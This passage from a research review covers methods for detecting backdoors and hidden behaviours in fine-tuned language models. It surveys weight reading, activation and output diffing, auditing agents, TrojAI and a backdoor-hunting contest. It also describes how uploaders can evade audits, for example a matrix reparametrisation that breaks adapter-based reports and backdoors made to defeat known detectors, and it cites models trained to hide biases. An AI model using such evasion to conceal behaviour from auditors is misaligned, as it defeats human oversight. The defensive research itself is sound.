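Nearly all of these test models had a behaviour that researchers had planted and could name. A fine-tune on Hugging Face may instead have become less safe by accident, for example because training on ordinary customer-support chats weakened its refusals. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 public adapters for two base models. They ran the fine-tunes and the base models on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and malware, and recorded whether each fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither in each category. They then tested whether an introspection adapter could report the direction of the change.

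They also designed a "delta-aware" adapter. In a standard introspection adapter, each layer adds a correction to the base model's output and the fine-tune's change. The delta-aware adapter receives the base output $W_0x$ and the change $\Delta W x$ separately, so it can process the change directly. For comparison, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the model's activations. The table gives the percentage of correct directions for fine-tunes whose uploaders did not appear in the training data.

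| Base model | Risk categories | Most common answer | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Familiar | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | New | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Familiar | 53.7 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | New | 51.0 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

The most-common-answer column shows the accuracy of giving the same answer every time without looking at the model. The standard adapter was less accurate than this baseline in three of the four settings and seven points more accurate in the other. Even the delta-aware adapter beat the baseline by less than one point on new categories for Gemma. The test set contained only about a tenth of the 213 fine-tunes, so small differences mean little. Accuracy also favors the baseline when one answer is much more common than the others. On a measure that gives each answer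 equal weight, both adapters beat the baseline in every setting, though the probe often did as well as the adapters or better.

These are the most realistic results for introspection adapters so far, and they are far weaker than DIT's 4.76 out of 5. They also cover only safety changes that an analyst with enough computing power could measure directly by running the models on a benchmark.

### Reading weights from outside

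Another design gives the suspect model's weights to a second model as data, without running the suspect model. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) did this without subtracting a base model's weights. They trained Qwen2.5 3B to answer questions about tiny transformers that classify short token sequences into ten classes. They converted each row of a weight matrix into a vector the size of Qwen's token embeddings and marked which matrix it came from. Qwen receives these vectors, followed by a question such as "Does this model have dead neurons?", and picks a short answer from a fixed list.

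The language model trained on about 4,400 networks, none of them backdoored. Many had deliberate but harmless faults, such as added noise, disabled neurons or amplified attention weights. To test for backdoors, Kabra and colleagues asked 13 questions about each network and added up how suspicious the answers were. On the standard attack, with the trigger at the first position, the AUC was 0.93. A threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks also wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. On a mix of four kinds of attack, the AUC was 0.81.

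A hand-made statistic based on the strength of two attention matrices did slightly better than the oracle on standard attacks in that mix, with an AUC of 0.93 against 0.89. The oracle did better on unfamiliar attacks. Its AUC was 0.74 when the trigger was in the last position and 0.77 when the backdoor was very weak, while the statistic was close to guessing on both (0.52 and 0.45). Kabra and colleagues didn't test whether a small classifier trained on the same harmless faults would do just as well as the oracle, so it isn't clear how much the language model contributes.

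The target networks have about 2,000 weights each. A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has more than 8,000 times as many, so a language model couldn't take in a full-sized model row by row. The oracle also gives fixed answers rather than open-ended descriptions, so it can report a strong attention pathway but not that a model promotes the NBA.

*LoRAcles* (2026) comes closer to DIT's aim of free description while keeping the model that reads the weights separate from the model under examination. It reads LoRA adapters, which makes the input much smaller. The researchers trained up to 100,000 adapters, each on a small set of ordinary documents, then trained a model to read an adapter's weights and answer questions about its documents. The documents supply the answers, which gets around the shortage of labelled fine-tunes. The versions for Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.3 70B can also describe some behaviours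 of full fine-tunes.

The paper reports the best results yet on AuditBench and the first better-than-trivial results at describing triggers defined by meaning, which had been in doubt after DIT failed with three-digit codes. But the readers' descriptions often contain invented details and cover only the most prominent changes, so they would probably omit a small backdoor inside a large, useful fine-tune.

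### Recovering the instructions behind an adapter

A description of a weight difference is easier to judge when there is a written original to compare it with. Developers often give AI agents "skills", which are documents of a few hundred to a few thousand words on how to do a certain kind of work. Some now convert these documents into LoRA adapters to keep prompts short. In *From LoRA to Language*, Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the documents from the adapters. They listed the key instructions in each original beforehand and counted how many the recovered version contained.

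Their best method resembles DIT. They attach the skill adapter to its base model, add a small adapter trained on about 11,000 other skills, and have the combined model write the document. This method recovered 39% to 44% of the key instructions of 37 unseen skills, but about 39% of the statements in its documents had no support in the originals.

They also tried to read the adapter without running it. A trained encoder could match all 37 adapters to the right document from a list of 237, so the weights identify the skill. Getting the encoder to pass on what the document said was much harder. A language model that wrote from the encoded weights recovered 22.7% of the instructions, but it still recovered 22.5% when given the weights of a different skill. It had learned to write plausible skill documents without using the adapter. For the method that runs the adapter, the same swap reduced recovery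 from 39–44% to 1.3–1.5%, because the model wrote the other skill's document instead.

Even the running method worked only when the adapter had been trained to store the document. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues trained other adapters on answers that followed a skill, without showing them the document. The method recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions from these adapters, less than the 8% it recovered with a wrong adapter. The adapters did change the model's behaviour, producing about half as much improvement as the written skill. An agent that could question the running models was better at describing such adapters. Most fine-tunes on Hugging Face probably resemble this second group, since people usually train on examples of a behaviour rather than a description of it.

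### Distinguishing a description from a guess

A good guess can score well if the marker rewards plausible text. Swapping the weights exposes this, and Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues turn the swap into a measurement. For a reader that assigns probability $P$ to a document $s$ of $|s|$ tokens, they compute

$$G=\frac{1}{|s|}\left[\ln P(s\mid\text{its own adapter})-\ln P(s\mid\text{another adapter})\right]$$

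and average it over many pairs. If the reader ignores the adapter, $G$ is zero. For the encoder it was 0.001, which amounts to about one bit of information over a document of 1,000 tokens. Merely naming one of 11,000 skills takes 13.4 bits. For the running method $G$ was about 3.6. *LoRAcle*, a weight reader for a 30-billion-parameter coding model, passes a similar check, with a gap of 0.87 on 181 fine-tunes that it had not seen in training.

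Researchers can run this test on a reader when they have correct descriptions, but a monitor doesn't have those for an unknown model. The test shows that the reader responds to the weights, but some of what the reader writes may still be false.

Another useful check is to compare a model's score with what it could get while ignoring part of the input. At one stage, Kabra and colleagues tried to get Qwen to carry out a tiny network's MLP calculation from its weights, but accuracy stopped at 45%. They then found that a classifier could reach 45.1% without seeing the MLP weights, because the MLP's input partly reveals the answer. DIT's hidden-topic result is much harder to explain this way, because there are so many possible topics that an adapter that ignored the weights would almost always be wrong. By contrast, Yoshida and colleagues' task has only three possible answers, and always giving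 the most common one is right about half the time.

A language model without training for the task is more likely to guess. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers as text, about 125,000 numbers per network, without tools or class names. Claude got some calculations right, such as working out that one network had been through about three training updates. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photos of animals and vehicles.

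Ahmed then changed the order of that network's outputs without changing what it had learned. The vehicles moved from outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found the group of four from the weights, but it named the outputs from its memory of CIFAR-10's usual order, so it mistook the car and the truck for a deer and a horse. All nine pairs of classes that it interpreted were wrong.

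A classifier for satellite images caused a similar error. Claude decided with 70% confidence that the network had learned from photos of animals, and it labelled the output for trees "frog". When Ahmed scrambled the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10, though its confidence fell from 90% to 45%. These tests cast some doubt on Takehi and colleagues' result with GPT-6 Astra and Breakout, where the prompt explained what each of the network's inputs represented. But Ahmed ran most of the tests once and on one LLM, and tracing 125,000 weights by hand may be more than any LLM could do in a single reply, so the results don't show that LLMs can never read weights without being trained to.

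A monitor can apply some of this to an unknown fine-tune by asking the same questions about a set of reference fine-tunes. If the reader reports secret loyalty to a country for a fifth of the references, the same report for the unknown fine-tune is weak evidence. If it repeatedly names a particular company for the unknown fine-tune but for none of the references, the claim is worth testing. Testing can be difficult with DIT because it reports a behaviour but not the trigger needed to produce it.

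### Relying on a model that someone else has altered

DIT and introspection adapters rely on the suspect model to produce a report, and the person who trained that model may not want one. The AuditBench results are somewhat reassuring, because the adapter drew correct reports from most models trained to deny their behaviour. However, that training was a defence against ordinary questions rather than the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so an attacker could attach one during training and teach the fine-tune to give an innocent answer. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that whoever certifies fine-tunes could keep the adapter private.

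Secrecy wouldn't prevent an attack that changes the coordinates in which the adapter works. Part of each attention head multiplies a vector by a value matrix $W_V$ and later by an output matrix $W_O$. For any invertible matrix $G$, an uploader can replace these with $GW_V$ and $W_OG^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so the model behaves exactly as before. But if an analyst now attaches an adapter that adds $C$ to the value matrix, the result is

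$$W_OG^{-1}(GW_V+C)=W_O(W_V+G^{-1}C).$$

The model acts as if the analyst had attached $G^{-1}C$ instead of $C$. If $G$ is far from the identity, that part of the adapter no longer does what it was trained to do, and the uploader can cause this without having seen the adapter. The replacement would make the weight difference suspiciously large, so an analyst who also checked the weights could notice it and perhaps reverse it. If the analyst only read the report, they might conclude that the model is clean when the adapter is actually broken.

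An external reader doesn't depend on the suspect model's cooperation, but the attacker still chooses the weights it reads. In one of their four attacks, Kabra and colleagues trained backdoored networks to look normal to simple statistical detectors, and the oracle's AUC was 0.82. They didn't test networks trained to evade the oracle itself.

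## Comparing the behaviour and activations of two models

An analyst can run the base model and the fine-tune on the same text and compare the results, instead of interpreting the weight difference. Running the models shows the combined effect of changes to hundreds of matrices, so the analyst doesn't have to work it out from the weights, which is one of the main difficulties of interpreting them. The analyst can compare the models' activations, the scores they give to possible next tokens (as in Bulut's six-task comparison), or their finished answers.

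### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of web text and recorded the residual stream halfway through the layers. For token position $j$, the average difference over the $N$ samples is

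$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tune}}_{n,j}-h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right),$$

where $h_{n,j}$ is the activation at position $j$ of sample $n$. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text. If the differences on three texts are $(2,1)$, $(2,-3)$ and $(2,2)$, the average is $(2,0)$, which keeps only the shift that all three share.

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) interprets this average in two ways. The first is to turn it into tokens, using either the logit lens or a technique called Patchscope, which worked better here. Patchscope's prompt lists several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again, and ends with a question mark. The analyst inserts a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$ at the question mark, and the model tends to continue with a token that the vector represents. The second is steering, which adds a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$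 to the fine-tune's activations at every token as it generates text. An LLM helps find the largest scale at which the text still makes sense.

One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers, so reading the data would not have revealed the preference. Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee".

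Minder and colleagues gave the tokens and the steered text to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the goal of the fine-tuning. They tested the agent on 33 fine-tunes of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat lover. Another LLM, which was given the right answer, scored each description from 1 to 5. For comparison, a second agent could only chat with the base model and the fine-tune.

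| Agent | Prompts allowed | Scored 2 or more | Scored 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A score of 2 was easy to reach. An agent could earn it by answering "business strategy" for a fine-tune trained on documents about rising productivity at Mercedes. For the harmful-advice models, it could score 2 by naming the field, such as medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. A score of 4 required recognising that something was unsafe. The 30% figure is therefore a better guide to whether a monitor could tell a harmful medical model from a useful one.

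The results depended little on which ancestor the researchers used. They compared ten of the false-fact fine-tunes with the original base models instead of the chat models that were their immediate parents. The differences then also included all of the chat training, but the agent did about as well as before. The method worked on both full fine-tunes and LoRA adapters, with slightly stronger traces in the full fine-tunes. Which matrices an adapter changes doesn't matter for ADL, because their effects all end up in the residual stream.

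### Crosscoders

An average can hide a change that occurs only in some contexts. Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders to separate the changes from one another. A crosscoder is a dictionary of thousands of features learned from both models' activations. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tune, and only a few features are active at a time. If a feature's direction is much longer in the fine-tune than in the base model, the feature may represent something that fine-tuning added.

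*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) reports that standard crosscoders tend to miss narrow fine-tunes. Crosscoders are trained to reconstruct activations accurately, and a small, rare change adds little to the reconstruction error. The paper's version adds a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, and assigns 80% of the dictionary to that difference. This version matched ADL on ten narrow fine-tunes of models with up to 9 billion parameters.

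But it uses far more tokens than ADL. Each comparison used about 200 million tokens of training data, including 200,000 answers that the two models had to generate. ADL computes its averages from 50,000 tokens per model, although steering adds to that.

### Why research fine-tunes are easy to read

These traces are strong partly because of how researchers make test models. To teach a model one false fact, Minder and colleagues trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents about the same subject, such as an unusual way to bake cakes. A model can get better at predicting such documents by giving cake-related words a higher probability in all text, even at the start of an unrelated web page.

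To test this explanation, they replaced the part of the fine-tune's activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part from the base model:

$$\tilde h=h^{\text{fine-tune}}-\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{T}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\left(h^{\text{fine-tune}}-h^{\text{base}}\right).$$

Replacing activations along the direction of the constant shift made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. The third model had changed so much that replacing its activations along almost any direction did some damage. The constant shift is therefore a form of overfitting that helps on the training documents and usually hurts elsewhere.

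If every training document reinforces the same bias, adding unrelated documents should weaken it. Minder and colleagues found that adding 4,000 ordinary documents to the 40,000 made the traces much weaker. When they added 40,000, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 in any setting. This mixed training also weakened the smallest Llama model's belief in the false facts, but it weakened the other two models' belief much less. In a separate experiment, they mixed ordinary chats into the harmful-advice data. The traces weakened, though the ADL agent still did better than the chat-only one. The models were nearly as misaligned as before, so a faint trace doesn't imply a weak behaviour.

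The few tests on realistic fine-tunes support the same conclusion. Comparing Qwen and Llama base models with their official chat versions produced no clear trace of the chat training, except possibly seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", which may not be a real trace. Three public models adapted to interpret medical, food and satellite images had only faint traces of their training. An agent with ADL and no prompts still described that training better than a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The ADL agent lost most of this advantage when it had five prompts, because it couldn't send images and wasted its prompts describing imaginary ones. A better prompt would have been "Tell me about this image" with no image attached, because the base model usually refuses to answer, while the fine-tunes often describe something like their training images.

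A monitor therefore shouldn't expect to identify the purpose of 91% of the fine-tunes on Hugging Face. Some uploaders train on one small dataset, and their models may be as easy to interpret as the laboratory ones. A model trained on many kinds of data, one of which teaches an undeclared behaviour, is much harder to interpret.

The same caution probably applies to weight reading, although Minder and colleagues measured activations. Many of the fine-tunes in the weight-reading experiments were also narrow, such as Goel and colleagues' models, each fine-tuned on a single topic. A weight difference should be harder to interpret when the model learned many things during fine-tuning instead of one. Consistent with this, Bulut's method detected fewer backdoors when backdoor examples made up less of the training data.

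### Diff Mining

ADL needs a shift large enough to stand out in an average. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, August 2026) proposes looking instead for small increases in token scores that recur across many texts. This method needs only the models' output scores, not their activations.

In the extraction stage, both models read the same text $x$, and the analyst computes how much fine-tuning raised the score $\ell$ of each possible next token $v$:

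$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{fine-tune}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{base}}(x).$$

These are the scores before the model converts them into probabilities. The recommended settings use the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts.

In the aggregation stage, the analyst lists the 100 tokens that gained most in each context, then counts how many of the 30,000 lists each token is on:

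$$s(v)=\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\left[v\text{ is among the 100 largest increases in }x\right].$$

The 100 tokens with the highest counts serve as a description of the fine-tune. If the lists were random, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be on 0.1% of them. For the cat-loving model, " cats" was on 11.7% of the lists, but the code fragment ";base" was on 11.4%, so a high count alone doesn't show that a token is meaningful.

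A token can get a high count even if it is always too unlikely for the model to write. This should help when other training data has diluted the signal. Kocher and colleagues tested this on a Qwen3 1.7B model trained on the false baking facts and varying amounts of ordinary text, up to twice the amount of baking text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than ADL and led to better descriptions from an agent. However, the test covered only one model and one subject, and it used ADL's logit-lens tokens rather than the better ones from Patchscope.

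They also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to exploit 52 scoring biases and then to hide them. "AI" was on 60.6% of the lists, " Kotlin" (a programming language) on 14.9% and " chocolate" on 12.5%. The model has one bias about Kotlin code and another about putting chocolate in recipes. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

That is close to the 16 biases that Shenoy and colleagues' adapter reported for such a model, but a token is much less informative than a report. " Kotlin" doesn't show that the bias is against one particular feature of the language. The researchers also already had a list of biases to match the tokens against. An auditor without the list would have to work out which tokens mattered, because "XYZ", "2" and " for" ranked high too.

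The choice of text affected which tokens ranked highest. With multilingual text instead of English web pages, " color" became the top token, followed by many names of colours. This matches a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers. With school maths problems, " odds" rose to fourth place, matching a bias about how to write probabilities. An analyst who doesn't know what a fine-tune contains would need to try several kinds of text.

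If a fine-tune has several purposes, a single list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They build a matrix $M$ with a row for each context and a column for each token, keep only the largest score increases, and find two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

$$M\approx WH.$$

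Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each group appears in each context. For a model with false beliefs about both baking and comments in computer code, one group consisted of baking words in English and Chinese. Another was mostly programming words but also included "Cake". A third consisted mainly of fragments of capitalised words, which came from the headings in the training documents.

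Unlike ADL on chat models, Diff Mining produced a clear result on at least one broad public fine-tune, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek's R1. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which are typical of models that reason at length before answering. A user would notice the same thing after one or two questions, so the example doesn't show that the method can find something hidden in a broad fine-tune. Diff Mining can also mislead. When the researchers mixed more web text into the baking model's training data, pornographic words often became prominent, although nobody had intended to teach them.

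### Comparing finished answers

An analyst who can see only the models' answers can have an LLM compare them. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. An LLM listed the differences within each pair of answers. Software grouped similar differences, and an LLM summarised each group as a hypothesis that one model shows a behaviour more than the other.

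They compared this with a more complex method that uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features, similar to what a crosscoder does for two models. A separate LLM reads all the answers, and the autoencoder finds features that occur more often in one model's answers than in the other's.

To test the hypotheses, Kempf and colleagues had an LLM judge apply them to 500 new prompts. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared. Its accuracy is the share of those cases in which the hypothesis was right about the model. The two methods did about equally well on both measures. The plain LLM comparison produced more general descriptions, such as greater use of tables, while the autoencoder method reported greater use of pipe and hyphen characters.

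Both methods revealed that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. This hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). Only the LLM comparison showed that the fine-tune's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the base model.

Neither method detected that a version of Gemma 2 9B had learned to assume the user is a woman. The researchers rechecked the answers and found that the model had never stated this assumption; few of the prompts gave it a reason to. A more sophisticated analysis of the same answers wouldn't have helped, though Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have.

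The study therefore supports trying the simple method first when only answers are available. It doesn't show that comparing answers works as well as ADL or weight reading, because both of its main methods used only answers. In a realistic case, both methods found undocumented differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Most of the differences were stylistic.

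### Auditing with the training data

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has the customer's training data, which a monitor of public models usually lacks. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an agent for such a company using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent could read the data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and write code. It then gave the fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

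They tested it on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models, auditing each 20 times. The individual training examples in the harmful sets passed content filters. Many of the resulting models also seemed safe until someone prompted them in a particular way, such as with a trigger or in a cipher.

With all its tools, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 audits of harmful fine-tunes (56.2%) at a false positive rate of 1% (one of the 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes).

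| Tools available | Harmful audits flagged at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Questioning the models | 1.4% |
| Reading the training data | 23.1% |
| Questioning and reading | 20.3% |
| Questioning, reading and an adaptable benchmark | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The data helped mainly by showing the agent how to question the model. In one audit, the agent learned a cipher from three training examples, asked a harmful question in that cipher and decoded the model's harmful answer. Without such clues, the agent had almost no chance of asking in the right way.

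The detection rate is sensitive to a few high scores among the audits of harmless fine-tunes. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false positives, the rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2%. Some of the high scores had a real basis, because harmless training can weaken a model's refusals and a persistent auditor can find the weakness. Verdicts were more reliable when a second agent reviewed ten separate audits. With only the data and the ability to question the models, this arrangement detected 49.4% of the harmful fine-tunes without a false positive, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

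A monitor of Hugging Face could expect a result closer to the 1.4% from the same agent. Current LLMs are much more capable than Sonnet 4 and would probably do better, but even a very skilled auditor can't guess an arbitrary trigger phrase. The tokens from ADL or Diff Mining could make up for some of the missing clues. Egler and colleagues also suggest giving the agent model-diffing tools.

### What each approach requires

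The methods differ in what an analyst must have before starting:

| Method | Must run the fine-tune | Information from the fine-tune | Other material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring weights against the vocabulary | No | Weights | Reference fine-tunes |
| ADL | Yes | Activations | Ordinary text |
| Diff Mining | Yes | A score for every token | Ordinary text |
| LLM comparison of answers | Yes | Answers | Varied prompts |
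| Auditing agent | Yes | Answers | Training data |

Running a stranger's model takes more trust than reading its weights. If a repository includes its own code, the analyst should run that code on an isolated machine. If another company hosts the fine-tune, the analyst has to trust that company to run the weights the uploader published. But comparing the two models' answers works even when nobody has published the weights.

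Saving compute isn't a strong reason to compare weights instead. Diff Mining runs each model on 30,000 tokens, and the analyst can reuse the base model's scores for every other fine-tune of that base. The method requires both models to have the same token vocabulary. Comparing answers takes more compute, because each model has to write about a thousand full answers and an LLM has to read them all.

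In theory, the main advantage of reading weights is still that it doesn't require the trigger. None of the 33 fine-tunes that Minder and colleagues tested had a secret trigger, so their results don't show whether ADL would find a backdoor. The bias about Spanish answers in Kocher and colleagues' experiments is somewhat similar to a backdoor, and it became visible only when they changed the text.

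Without using the trigger, Bulut's output comparison did at least as well as the weight page. Output probabilities also did as well as truncated weight differences on the AuditBench models. On the evidence so far, an analyst who can safely run both models has little reason to rely on weights alone.

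## Limits set by model size and by deliberate concealment

Most of the evidence that reading weights works comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade the method. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that people also fine-tune, has 671 billion parameters. A malicious uploader could also read the published research and try to design a backdoor that evades detection.

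### Results by model size

| Method | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight oracle | 2,000 | AUC of 0.93 on standard backdoors |
| Scoring tokens to find a trigger | 0.5 billion | 6 of 6 triggers |
| Page of tokens read by an LLM | 1 billion | 9 of 9 backdoored models |
| One statistic of an adapter's weights | 7 billion | AUC of 0.65 |
| WeightWatch (also runs the model) | 7 billion | At least 93% of triggered completions in eight of nine setups |
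| Singular directions read as words | 671 billion | One of three hidden behaviours |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. Lelle offers a closer comparison because the adapter statistic had an AUC of 1.00 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also got perfect results, but only on models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. PEFTGuard did well at 7 billion parameters, though only on familiar attacks and with a large labelled collection of adapters.

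*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* gives only weak evidence about trigger recovery in larger models. In three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a word from the trigger ranked between 370th and 666th on the raw score. Khilar never ran the standardised score at that size, although it had made the method work on two smaller base models where raw scores failed.

One reason for size to matter is dilution. If a backdoor shifts some measurement by $d$ in $m$ of a model's $M$ matrices, the average over all of them moves by only

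$$\frac{m}{M}\,d.$$

Ten affected matrices out of 200 move the average by 5% of $d$, but ten out of 2,000 move it by only 0.5% of $d$. Ordinary variation between clean fine-tunes could easily hide the smaller shift.

Scoring each direction or token separately avoids the averaging, but a larger model has more candidates that might stand out by chance. If the scores were random draws from a bell curve, this effect would be small. The highest of 262,144 scores would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of a hundred times as many would be about 5.5. Scores from real weight differences are less predictable. In Khilar's clean models, the highest standardised score ranged from 0.9 to 14.7 depending on which matrices the method read. On one backdoored model, the method found the trigger when it read three layers but missed it when it read many more.

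Introspection adapters, which run the suspect model, improved with model size and worked on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. So size limits some extraction methods more than others.

### The TrojAI programme's verdict

The longest-running test of weight analysis was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when there is a reference set of comparable models for calibrating the detector. On large, complex models its effectiveness "degrades significantly", because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant.

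Trigger inversion, which runs the model and searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. In a 2024 round with large language models, a related method perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones by searching for unusually well-memorised text.

One of the programme's weight-based detectors was a logistic regression on individual weights. Across six rounds of image, language and game-playing models, its AUC was between 0.96 and 1.00 in four, 0.89 in another and 0.52 in the remaining one, where the best other detector reached 0.93. That round involved object detection, but so did one where its AUC was 0.96. None of the six rounds used large language models, and the rounds differed in task, trigger and architecture, so these figures can't show how much of the decline is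 due to size.

In the same experiments, subtracting a reference model's weights first raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 on one set of object detectors, but made no difference on the game-playing models. A monitor with the right base model therefore has an advantage over someone who has only the fine-tuned model. But Lelle's method also used weight differences, and it still failed at 7 billion parameters.

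### A contest with 671-billion-parameter models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street challenged the public to find backdoors in three fine-tunes of DeepSeek-V3. The organisers used 20,000 GPU hours for training, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. They gave entrants the full weights and a 7-billion-parameter model as a warm-up.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* summarises the official results. About 15 people found the warm-up backdoor, which makes the model spell out the golden ratio when it sees the first 15 digits of pi. Three people fully identified the behaviour of the first large model, which works out the next position when given a starting position for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. Nobody fully identified the other two backdoors.

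*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* found the Game of Life behaviour by reading weights, after weeks of unsuccessful work with prompts and activations. The strongest singular directions in three neighbouring layers matched tokens such as "O" and ".O", which the puzzle uses to draw live and dead cells. Gemini suggested the connection when given a list of these tokens, and a test prompt confirmed it. Claude and ChatGPT did not make the connection when given similar lists.

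In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, another entrant, Kruger (2026), decomposed the same weight difference and found the same evidence, many "." and "O" tokens, but dismissed it as noise and pursued "October" instead. In the second model, the tokens "Edward" and "Earth" stood out. When told "You are Edward Earth", the model agreed to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it normally refused to do. Kruger announced solutions to all three models in March and withdrew them in May, when Jane Street published the results.

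Those false leads had passed a behavioural test, and so had others. Another entrant found that the system message "Current year: 2025." repeatedly made the first model write code that handled passwords insecurely, while the same message with 2026 did not, but that wasn't the trigger either. Reese and colleagues describe a similar problem with "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that models develop without anyone planting them. An analyst who recovers a suspicious word should therefore try it on the base model too, since that model may already show the behaviour.

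The contest makes it hard to blame size alone. For the writer who solved the Game of Life model, the same reading produced mostly junk on the warm-up model, which is about a hundredth of the size. What worked there was exaggerating the weight difference, using

$$W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\Delta W$$

with $\alpha$ around 5. The model then recited the golden ratio without its trigger. Running the large models this way would have cost too much. The kind of trigger probably mattered at least as much as the number of parameters, because a grid made of two repeated symbols leaves an unusually recognisable list of tokens.

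### Uploaders who know the detector

Khilar tested trigger recovery under the usual assumption in security research that an attacker knows how the defence works. Against attackers who took simple precautions, the method found 12 of 14 triggers in one test and 10 of 12 in another, but it failed completely against two better-informed kinds of attacker.

One attacker reduced recovery to 0 of 16 models. In eight of them, the backdoor worked as well as before. The attacker had disguised the other eight differently, and four of those lost the backdoor. The other attacker reduced recovery from 2 of 2 models to 0 of 2 at each of four settings. In all eight resulting models, the trigger worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change.

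In those eight models, a token from the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method reads, but no longer ranked first overall. Reporting the top candidate from each of the ten places would have found every trigger. Khilar doesn't present this as a defence, because nobody has measured how many false alarms it would cause and an attacker could adapt to it.

Most of the other weight-based methods, including Kabra and colleagues' oracle, have no published test against an attacker who knows how they work. Running the model can also fail to expose a backdoor. Researchers in the TrojAI programme built one that evaded several forms of trigger inversion and remained effective.

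### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

Each of those attackers defeated a particular detector, and a better one might catch them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove something stronger. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company hides a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount. For certain kinds of network, no efficient test $D$ can tell that classifier from an honest one, even with all the weights and the training data:

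$$\left|\Pr[D(\text{backdoored})=1]-\Pr[D(\text{honest})=1]\right|\approx 0.$$

A test that flags 90% of the backdoored classifiers will also flag almost the same share of honest ones. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, some of them related to modern cryptography, are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. The company also has to control the random numbers used in training.

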